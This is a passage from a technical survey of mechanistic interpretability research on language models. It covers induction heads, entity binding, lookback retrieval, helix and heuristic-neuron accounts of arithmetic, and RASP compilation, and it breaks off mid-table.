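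Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, would ask for a more specific prediction. They distinguish causal relevance, meaning that changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the part does. Rival accounts can agree that a part is causally relevant but disagree about its role. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The sudden effect comes partly from disturbing other circuits, so it doesn't show what the region itself does. The paper also considers how parts depend on one another, using the example of a brain region in mice that stays active while the animal prepares a movement. The activity might depend on one hemisphere alone, on two redundant copies, or on each hemisphere supporting the other. When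 experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay before the movement. It took both results to suggest that the two halves are partly redundant and can restore each other.

Hu and colleagues also suggest looking for what stays the same when the details change. Sparse autoencoders trained several times on the same activations may find different individual features that occupy much the same subspace. A claim about the subspace would then be better supported than a claim about any one feature, and two researchers with different lists of features might disagree less than they thought.

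Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to change it. That is probably enough for someone who wants to edit a fact, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the network will do on untested inputs, because explanations that agree on every test so far can still disagree there.

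## How attention retrieves information from the context

Explanations of how a model looks up information in its prompt all treat attention as a key-value memory, like a feed-forward layer, except that the model fills this memory from the prompt. These explanations have agreed on easy tests but disagreed on harder ones. One simple explanation predicts the result of almost every swap when the prompt contains two or three people, but with twenty people it fails in the middle of the list.

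### Where to look and what to copy

An attention head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V produce its queries, keys and values, and W_O maps the result back to the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that these matrices matter only in two pairs. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at the position the head is updating and xⱼ the stream at that position or an earlier one. Leaving out a constant scaling factor,

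```
score(i, j)  = xᵢᵀ·W_QK·xⱼ                          W_QK = W_Qᵀ·W_K
weight(i, j) = softmax of the scores over all j ≤ i
output(i)    = Σⱼ weight(i, j)·W_OV·xⱼ              W_OV = W_O·W_V
```

W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them. This split is exact even for an untrained head, as is the sum over neurons in a feed-forward layer.

This split leads to a predictable kind of mistake. Once the weights are fixed, what a head copies from an earlier token doesn't depend on the token it is copying to. Suppose one head learns the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". From both "in" and "at" it looks back to "keep", and W_OV then raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" together, so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of small models with a single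 attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Most heads in these models copied tokens. In one model, 10 of the 12 mainly raised the score of whatever token they looked at.

### An induction head, step by step

With two attention layers, a model can find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues call a head that does this an induction head. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) build on work by Bietti and colleagues to write out weights that produce this behaviour. Their derivation assumes that the vectors for different tokens have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors in a high-dimensional space.

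Take the text "START A B C A".

1. At each position, a head in the first layer looks at the token before and adds a recoded copy of it. At the position of B it adds Φ·A, where Φ is that head's W_OV. The recoding keeps "the previous token was A" separate from "this token is A".
2. In the second layer, the induction head's key matrix turns Φ·A back into A and ignores the rest of the stream. The key at B's position is therefore A.
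3. At the last position, the query is the current token, A. It matches the key at B's position and no other.
4. W_OV copies B from that position and raises B's score as the next token.

| Token | Previous token, used as the key | Score against the final A |
|---|---|---|
| START | START (it has only itself to look at) | 0 |
| A | START | 0 |
| B | A | 1 |
| C | B | 0 |
| A | C | 0 |

The softmax turns these scores into an attention weight of only 40% on B's position. If the entries of W_QK were ten times larger, that attention weight would be above 99.9%.

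Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer model with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which words follow which don't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The heads' weights also fitted the account. W_QK tended to match identical tokens and W_OV tended to copy them, although the researchers say their summary measure of copying is imperfect. They found induction heads in large models too. But the analysis leaves out feed-forward layers, and many heads interact with those layers, so it can cover less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters.

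Wang and Sato's model includes a feed-forward layer that stores how often each token followed each other token in training. The final score of B is roughly the attention weight on it plus the logarithm of its training probability. If B followed A 10% of the time in training, the logarithm is −2.3, and a perfect match in the prompt adds only 1, for a total of −1.3. A token that followed A half the time scores −0.7 without appearing in the prompt, so it still scores higher than B. The induction head has to be several times stronger before the prompt can override what the model learned in training.

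The theory predicts that how strongly the first-layer head learns to find the previous token also depends on how the model encodes position. The strength weakens further into the text if the model gives each position its own vector, but stays the same throughout if it encodes distances between tokens. Both results describe one step of gradient descent on an idealised model, so they are at best a guide to what full training produces.

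### Swapping keys and values separately

Psychologists have long described human memory in similar terms. In cue-based theories of sentence comprehension, a reader compares current cues with all stored candidates at once and retrieves the best match. In 2025 Gershman, Fiete and Irie argued that key-value memory links machine learning with psychology and neuroscience. On their account, the brain keeps one representation for finding a memory and another for its content. Forgetting could then be a failure to find a memory that is still stored, as when a name is on the tip of one's tongue. They supported the idea with two toy models.

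Dinh, Ding and colleagues looked for the same division of labour in language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (*Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, 2026). They paired prompts about different facts, matched for length, and replaced the keys, the values or both in one prompt with those from the other.

- With only the values swapped, the models gave the other prompt's answer between about 50% and 90% of the time, depending on the model.
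- With only the keys swapped, accuracy on the original fact fell to around 30% to 40%, but the models did not switch to the other answer.
- With both swapped, every model gave the other prompt's answer every time.

The first two results are expected if values hold content and keys help to find it. The perfect score for swapping both is less informative. If two prompts end in the same token and the swap covers every layer, the last position receives exactly what it would have received in the other prompt, so it must produce that prompt's answer.

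The team also tested passages the models had memorised from well-known books. They set the keys of distinctive words, such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar" for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, to zero in a few heads. In most models, this reduced verbatim recall more than doing the same to random words. Dinh and colleagues treat this as stopping other words from attending to the keywords, but a zero key gives an attention score of zero, which the softmax still turns into a positive weight. Since both experiments concern facts and texts from training, they show little about how a model keeps track of new information in a prompt.

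### Binding identifiers

A prompt that mentions two people and two countries raises the problem of binding: the model has to represent which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, a binding ID, and stores it by adding a vector:

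```
activation at "France"   = f(France) + b(0)
activation at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b(1)
```

Here f stands for the content and b for the label. "Alice" and "Bob" each have a label that matches the label of their country. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country whose label matches hers.

This account predicts different effects from swapping content and swapping labels. Replacing the activations at "France" with those at "Italy" from another prompt, where Italy is also in the first pair, should make the model answer that Alice lives in Rome and leave its answer for Bob as Bangkok. Swaps of this kind had the predicted effect in Meta's LLaMA 30B. To swap only the labels, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference b(1) − b(0) by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand". The model should then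 answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

The swap reduced accuracy on the original pairs from at least 99% to at most 3%. If it had only removed the information about the pairs, accuracy would have been about 50%, so the swap reversed almost all the answers. Swapping the labels of the people had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored accuracy to 97% or more. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In a version with three pairs, label vectors taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors and 33% for guessing. So the labels seem partly independent of the subject matter.

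The clearest results came from tests with only two pairs. Smaller models didn't show the mechanism, and models used a different one for a question-answering task. When labels were too close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which would be a problem for long lists if the model has to fit many labels into the same small region.

### Addresses, pointers and payloads

Binding IDs explain which things belong together, but not how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories about two characters who each fill a container. In a simplified version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

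Their account has five steps.

1. The model labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each number one of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each number two.
2. It copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". They serve there as an address, next to a payload: the label "drink two".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token, where they form a pointer.
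4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the payload, "drink two".
5. "Drink two" now acts as a pointer itself. A later attention layer uses it to find the word "coffee" and bring it to the last token.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. In a single attention head, the pointer supplies the query, the address supplies the key, and the payload supplies the value. An induction head also attends to an earlier position, but it relies on a first layer that only passes a token's identity to the next position. In a lookback, the model copies the same label to both the position that holds the information and the position where it will be used.

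For the main test, the researchers used a second story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are new. For example, Carla fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The answer to the same question is now "tea", which is drink one. A third story contains the original two sentences in reverse order.

| Activations replaced in the original run | Source | New answer |
|---|---|---|
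| None | | coffee |
| Last token, between layers 34 and 52 | Second story | beer |
| Last token, after layer 56 | Second story | tea |
| Both drink tokens, layers 33 to 38 | Third story | beer |

After layer 56, the last token contains the content itself, so the swap brought over the word "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, the same token contains only the pointer "drink one". Drink one is beer in the original story, so the swap makes the model answer "beer". Neither run gives that answer on its own, so the swap can't simply have copied an answer from one run to the other.

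The intervention in the last row changes the addresses but not the drinks. In the reversed story, "coffee" carries the labels for character one and container one, and "beer" carries those for character two and container two. The question still produces a pointer to number two, which now leads to "beer". The activations inserted at each drink token come from the same word in the reversed story, so the change in the answer must come from the order information the model had stored.

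These unusually specific predictions held in nearly all cases at the best layers. But the researchers kept only stories that the model answered correctly, and with two drinks the model had only one wrong answer to switch to. A model that labelled items "first" and "last" would also do as well on these tests as one that counted them.

The account is less complete for stories that state whether one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, in which a label for the sentence about visibility leads to information about the character being watched. Swapping that sentence's activations changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the later tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither swap changed the answer alone, but both together did. This is the expected result if an address and a pointer have to match, though the joint swap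 replaces so many activations that its success is weaker evidence than the failure of the separate swaps. The researchers could not determine exactly what the payload contains.

### Longer lists need more than position

In the lookback account, the model finds an answer by its place in the order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) asked whether this still works when the model has many things to keep track of. They compared three possible mechanisms for answering a question such as "What does Tim love?"

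- A positional mechanism stores the number of the relevant clause and retrieves the item there.
- A lexical mechanism stores the name in the question, "Tim", and retrieves the item bound to it.
- A reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, "tea", and retrieves "tea" if it occurs in the prompt.

The model needs the reflexive mechanism to answer questions like "Who loves tea?" when the context contains "Tim loves tea." A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the model cannot copy "tea" back to "Tim" as an address. Instead, it uses "tea" to find a pointer to "Tim", then follows that pointer to retrieve the name.

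Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers copied the last token's activations from one prompt to another with a different arrangement:

| Clause | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

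The relevant clause in the second prompt is the second one, so the positional mechanism predicts "jam" after the swap. The lexical mechanism looks up Ann in the original prompt and predicts "ale". The reflexive mechanism predicts "pie". A swap that carried over the finished answer would also produce "pie", even if the original prompt never mentioned pie. In that case, a reflexive pointer would have no target.

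In lists of 20 clauses, position almost entirely determined Gemma-2-2B's answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers were items from clauses close to the one indicated by position, so the model seems to represent position less precisely there. The lexical and reflexive signals were more precise and had more influence in the middle. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also fits the later finding that a purely positional description of Gemma held for the first few statements in a list and the last one.

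Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a simple model that adds up the three signals. It predicted the language models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement, and removing any one mechanism made its predictions worse. The earlier findings were therefore correct for short prompts, but those studies used too few items to reveal the other mechanisms.

Their results don't necessarily conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the position codes of the two people past each other caused almost no change in the answers. That experiment changed the tokens' apparent positions after the model had already labelled them. A label can record that a pair came second even if the later search doesn't use the positions of its tokens.

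### Retrieval when most layers are recurrent

Some newer language models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which keep a running memory of fixed size instead of accessing every earlier token. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) tested whether the same account of retrieval applies to these hybrids in *The Key Handoff*, using questions that require two lookups. Given "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", the model must find Alice before it can find the ball. They call Alice the key, although in an attention head she would supply the query.

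To test what the last token's activations encode, researchers copied them from the model's run on one story into its run on another. In the first story, row 14 places Alice in the office. In the second, Alice is in the garden, and row 14 places Bob in the kitchen. If the copied activations encode the answer, they should promote "office". If they encode Alice, they should promote "garden", and if they encode the row number, they should promote "kitchen".

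In all twelve models, the state at first behaved as if it contained Alice, and then an attention layer converted this information into a place. In Nemotron-H, an Nvidia hybrid, attention did 95% of this conversion, although only 4 of the model's 52 layers are attention layers. Eight heads in one of those four layers reproduced nearly the whole effect. After the last attention layer, copying the state no longer promoted "garden", but a linear probe could still read Alice from it. This is another case in which a probe finds information that the remaining layers do not use in the expected way.

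Row numbers also had some influence. In three hybrids, when Alice moved to a new place in the second story, that place ranked first among seven candidates 67% to 86% of the time. When the key and the row pointed to different places, the key's place ranked first only 28% to 39% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. These hybrids apparently use a mix of retrieval methods, as transformers do.

Recurrent layers can also act as a key-value memory. In the type most of these hybrids use, the output at position t is

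```
output(t) = Σₛ decay(s, t)·(Cₜ·Bₛ)·xₛ
```

Each earlier token s stores a value xₛ under a key Bₛ, and the current token retrieves values with a query Cₜ. The decay reduces the weight of older tokens, and there is no softmax. To test whether models use this memory after their last attention layer, Kale and colleagues replaced the memory with one from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the odds towards Alice's new place, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and less in the others. When they rearranged the rows, the effect followed Alice rather than her row.

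The effect was rarely large enough to change the answer, because attention had already put "garden" well ahead. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's update, the share of stories in which Nemotron-H ranked the new place first rose by 22 percentage points. The same model showed no such effect when the places were numbers. Nvidia derived the smaller of two models from the larger, but only the smaller one used its recurrent memory in this way. We therefore can't tell from a model's design whether retrieval stops at the last attention layer.

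## Arithmetic: one behaviour, several competing descriptions

A language model can complete "36+59=" with "95" in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. People who learned column addition start with the last digits. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Researchers have proposed three other procedures that language models might use. Most of this research uses open models whose tokenisers turn a number like 36 into a single token, so the model never receives the 3 and the 6 separately.

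### Neurons that each apply a narrow rule

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the four basic operations in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using numbers up to 300. Activation patching in the 8-billion-parameter Llama showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer at that position only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers examined the neurons in the later layers.

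They treated each neuron as a key-value memory. One neuron in layer 24, for example, fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal operands. No single neuron determines the answer, and the right number wins because it fits more of the active rules than any other. Suppose four neurons fire on 36+59, and each adds 1 to the score of every number that fits its rule:

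| Candidate | Between 80 and 110 | Ends in 5 | Tens digit is 9 | Odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 105 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

To count the neurons that behave this way, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers. For a rule that covered k prompts, they took the k prompts that most activated a neuron and counted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of them. By this standard, 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule. The standard is lenient for broad rules. Half of all prompts have an even first number, for example, so an arbitrary neuron would score about 50% on that rule.

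The circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.96, averaged over the four operations, and the score stayed high when the researchers kept only 200 neurons in each late layer. The score is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so it doesn't measure how often the circuit answers correctly. If the right answer had a logit of 19 and a wrong one had 20, the ratio would be 0.95, but the model would still answer incorrectly.

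Ablation is more informative about accuracy. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Removing neurons for several of the rules that a prompt satisfies reduced accuracy much further. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

This account is incomplete, because many of the rules concern the answer itself. A neuron can detect that a sum is between 80 and 110 by adding two signals that grow with the operands. Detecting that the sum ends in 5 is harder, because 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 must both activate the neuron while 6 + 8 must not.

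### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, suggest how a model could do this. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In all three, the activations for a number a roughly fit

```
helix(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]
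```

C is a fitted matrix that places these nine quantities in the residual stream. The first quantity grows steadily with a. Each cosine and sine pair works like a hand on a dial that completes a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on every dial:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
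| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last dial alone would give the answer if the model could read it perfectly. But 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on that dial, compared with 36° on the dial with period 10 and 180° on the dial with period 2, so the shorter periods make the answer precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried adding numbers by their positions along a straight line fitted to GPT-J's activations. The line fitted almost perfectly, but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right. GPT-J got more than 80% right.

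To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum and replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's approximation of a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new sum by 7.21. The real activation for that number raised it by 8.34, and an approximation from the nine directions of greatest variance raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variance on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

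In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for number tokens. With 1% of the neurons active and the rest fixed at their average values, the model still completed 80% of prompts. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with values from a periodic formula preserved about three-quarters of that performance.

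The account doesn't explain how layers 14 to 18 add the angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they use identities such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but could not isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama. They think Llama may use additional methods because its feed-forward layers are gated.

### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's 2025 account, based on attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer research model, describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that finds its last digit exactly. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic paper on the Haiku results, one feature responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs ending in 5. It works like an entry in a lookup table. For 36+59, the estimate would be in the nineties, where 95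 is the only number ending in 5. The model never has to carry a digit, but its estimate must be within about five of the true sum, because 85 and 105 also end in 5.

An attribution graph describes one prompt, so it does not by itself show what share of a model's correct sums the two paths explain. Some support comes from another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of addition features in that model's individual neurons, including a neuron in layer 21 that tracks the last digit of the sum. It credits Nikankin and colleagues with finding these features in neurons earlier.

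The lookup table may be partly an artefact of the method. A transcoder's sparsity penalty can favour a single feature for "ends in 6 and 9" where the network uses several neurons that also handle other digits. The feature would then correctly describe what those neurons do together on this sum, but the network would not contain a separate entry for each pair of digits.

### What the mistakes reveal

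GPT-J gets 19.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers are numbers. Of these numerical errors, 45.7% are ten too low and 27.9% are ten too high, so the typical mistakes on 36+59 would be 85 and 105. The two-path account predicts such mistakes when the size estimate fails and the last digit is right. The rule account explains them equally well, because 85 and 105 get the most votes after the correct answer, 95.

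Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the model's usual error, an answer ten too low, to how it reads the finished helix. Its scores for possible answers tend to rise and fall with a period of ten and to be higher for smaller numbers. A failure to carry could also turn 95 into 85, but it would make such errors especially common when the last digits add up to ten or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. Their explanation accounts for the usual size and direction of a mistake, but not for why the model fails on one sum and succeeds on a similar one.

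Nikankin and colleagues studied that question by comparing 50 prompts that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on those prompts, but this explains little, because low support for the right answer is almost what it means for the model to get a sum wrong.

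The two studies' results for GPT-J are also hard to combine. GPT-J answered only 23% of addition problems correctly in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used larger numbers and did not instruct the model to output only a number.

### Interventions that would separate the accounts

Several changes to the calculation of 36+59 could distinguish between the accounts.

- **Changing the last digit alone.** Suppose a researcher sets the dials with periods 2, 5 and 10 for the first number to their positions for 30, but leaves the period-100 dial and the linear part at 36. Column addition would give 89, because 0 + 9 requires no carry. The helix and two-path accounts predict 99, the number ending in 9 that is closest to the unchanged size of 95. The rule account predicts 99 too, if some neurons respond to size and others to the last digit.
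- **Replacing the sum.** Suppose the researcher copies the representation of the sum from 12+30 into the last position after it has formed. If the later layers read a shared sum, the model should answer 42. If the later neurons each apply their rules directly to the original operands, many of them should still favour 95.
- **Removing the units for 6 and 9.** A lookup table with one entry per digit pair should fail on 36+59 and 46+29 but still work on 37+59. If the same neurons rotate the dial for every pair of digits, removing some of them should make the last digit less certain in many other sums too.

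### Months, weekdays and hours in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model appears to calculate 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, although it represents the months around a circle and could find the answer by moving six steps along it. The paper reports an experiment on such questions that is close to replacing this sum.

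The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month and the number. At the last position, just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, they could change the month or the number separately. After that block, they could change the answer as a whole. They found the same pattern for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The circle of months became readable at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

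They then swapped the results between tasks. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February", about as reliably as the model normally answers such questions. The corresponding swap for weekdays and hours worked at least 40% of the time. Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14. Such swaps gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, which is strong evidence against addition around the circle of months, where 9 and 21 are the same position.

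These experiments also show where many of the errors arise. Llama correctly answered every month question with a sum of at most 12, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. It got "twenty months after October" wrong, yet the swap into addition could still recover the correct sum, 30. Of the swaps from wrongly answered prompts, 63% recovered the correct sum, so in many cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how that conversion works.

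Much of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its feed-forward layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the layer's other neurons instead reduced it only to 86%, with every other layer left intact. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the dial with the same period. One neuron fires when an even and an odd number add up to an odd number, so it should be active for 36+59. Removing that neuron and its counterpart for even sums shifted probability on the months task towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

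Gating may help perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. In the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input through the gate and the other through the second input vector, then multiply the results. The trigonometric identities require products of this kind. But in ordinary sums, all 28 neurons read a mix of both inputs through both vectors, and nobody has shown that these neurons compute the identities.

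### Symbols, words and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether the rule-applying neurons also work when the same calculation appears as Python code or a word problem. The study ranked neurons separately for each format in three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Replacing the shared neurons' activations with their averages quickly destroyed performance in every format, while doing so to random neurons had little effect.

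A model can solve a problem in one format and fail in another. In such cases, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures mostly come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. But both runs contained the same operands, and the copied neurons are in the late layers that write the answer, so the copying could have transferred a finished answer even if the failed run used a different method.

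The rule labels were less consistent across formats than the neurons. In the 8-billion-parameter model, only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons matched exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Some of this inconsistency may be noise around the 60% threshold for a match. Still, the evidence that the same neurons matter in each format is much stronger than the evidence that they apply the same rules.

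### One mechanism or three

For addition in Llama, the accounts mostly describe different grains of one mechanism. Suppose a late neuron reads the dial with period 10 and its key points to 180°, the position for sums ending in 5. If s is the sum, the neuron's input is proportional to

```
cos(2π(s − 5)/10)
```

This is 1 when s is 95, about 0.81 when s is 94 or 96, and −1 when s is 90. A researcher who recorded only the neuron's strongest activations would give it the rule "the answer ends in 5". Most rules in Naganna and colleagues' data have this form. About 79% of the labels for shared addition neurons on symbolic sums in the largest model concern the result, as we would expect if many neurons take as input a sum that earlier neurons computed. The two paths are also consistent with this, since short periods specify the last digit, and long periods and the linear part specify the size.

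Researchers still disagree about whether the model uses an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of memorised rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an ordered procedure with an intermediate sum. The swaps between months and numbers favour an intermediate sum, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, because there is no reason to expect independent rules about months to produce 14. A model can compute that sum with a few dozen specialised neurons, so finding neurons that follow narrow rules doesn't show that there is no algorithm.

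The agreement may not extend much further. GPT-J has no gated layers, so it must multiply in some other way if it uses the trigonometric identities. Models that split numbers into single digits need a way to recombine the digits. Of the three accounts, only the rule account covers multiplication and division in detail. The helix performed comparatively poorly as a description of the one multiplication task on which Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it.

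## Networks built or trained to fit a description

Nobody knows for certain which steps Llama uses to add numbers, so researchers cannot check competing accounts against a known answer. They can avoid this problem by starting from a description and building or training a network to fit it. Such networks are usually less accurate than ordinary models or need more computing time, and findings about them may not hold for ordinary models.

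### A language made of transformer operations

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in 2021, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the layers of a transformer. It has three main kinds of operation. A program starts with two variables, `tokens` and `indices`, which hold the token and the position number at every position.

- `select` compares positions and marks, for each one, which positions it should look at.
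- `aggregate` averages a variable over the marked positions. Together with `select`, it does the work of an attention head.
- Elementwise operations compute something at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

This program reverses a string:

```
share    = aggregate(select all positions, indices == 0)
target   = 1/share − 1 − indices
reversed = aggregate(select positions where indices == target, tokens)
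```

For the input "cat", the variables take these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | c | a | t |
| `share` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| `target` | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `reversed` | t | a | c |

The first attention layer averages a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives one divided by the length. The first feed-forward layer converts this to the length and subtracts to find the mirror position. The second attention layer copies the token from that position, and the second feed-forward layer is unused. The program assumes that every position can attend to every other, so a model like GPT-2, whose heads attend only to the current and earlier positions, would have to write the reversed string after the original.

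A RASP program is an intermediate-level description in a strict sense. It specifies the order of the steps and which type of layer does each one, but not the weights. It also covers strings of any length, whereas a circuit usually describes prompts of one fixed form.

### Compiling programs into weights

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. It converts each elementwise operation into feed-forward weights and each `select` and `aggregate` pair into an attention head, then assigns them to layers. Sun and Toneva, who used compiled models in their study of equivalent interpretations, cite two public collections, one of 121 programs and one of 86.

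These models are useful for testing interpretability methods because the right answer is known. If a circuit-finding method misses the head that fetches the mirror token, or includes the idle feed-forward layer, it has made a mistake. A method that succeeds on a compiled model can still fail on a network with superposition, because a compiled model contains only the parts its program needs and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

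Compilation takes little computing time, but somebody has to write the program first, and nobody can write one that handles ordinary English. Tracr shows that a transformer can run a given program, but not that training would produce it.

### Learning a program, and recovering one

In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained a transformer that can be converted into a program, so nobody has to write the program by hand. They modified the transformer so that every variable takes one of a fixed set of values and every head attends to a single position. Any weights learned under these limits correspond to a valid program, which the researchers can print out. Their algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and reversing, used sequences of about 8 to 16 tokens, and accuracy fell behind that of ordinary transformers as the sequences got longer. The printed program is faithful to the modified transformer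 by construction, but an ordinary transformer trained on the same task may solve it differently.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) applied a two-stage method to small transformers with no such limits.

1. They rewrite the whole network as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if each normalisation step can be replaced by a linear one, but the program is enormous. A model with four layers and four heads gave 16,201,616 lines.
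2. They remove every part whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions, and replace the remaining matrices with simple rules such as "key equals query" wherever the predictions survive it.

The 16-million-line program came from a model that had learned to name the most frequent character in a string, and it shrank to three lines. It averages all the tokens to get each character's share of the string, then uses those shares as scores. The program from a model trained to copy strings without repeated characters contained the two steps of an induction head, although nobody had set up the method to find them.

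Huang and colleagues used small tasks, training models with one to four layers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and testing them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a program as a success if it matched the model's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

| | Models that coped with longer inputs | Programs recovered | Models that did not cope | Programs recovered |
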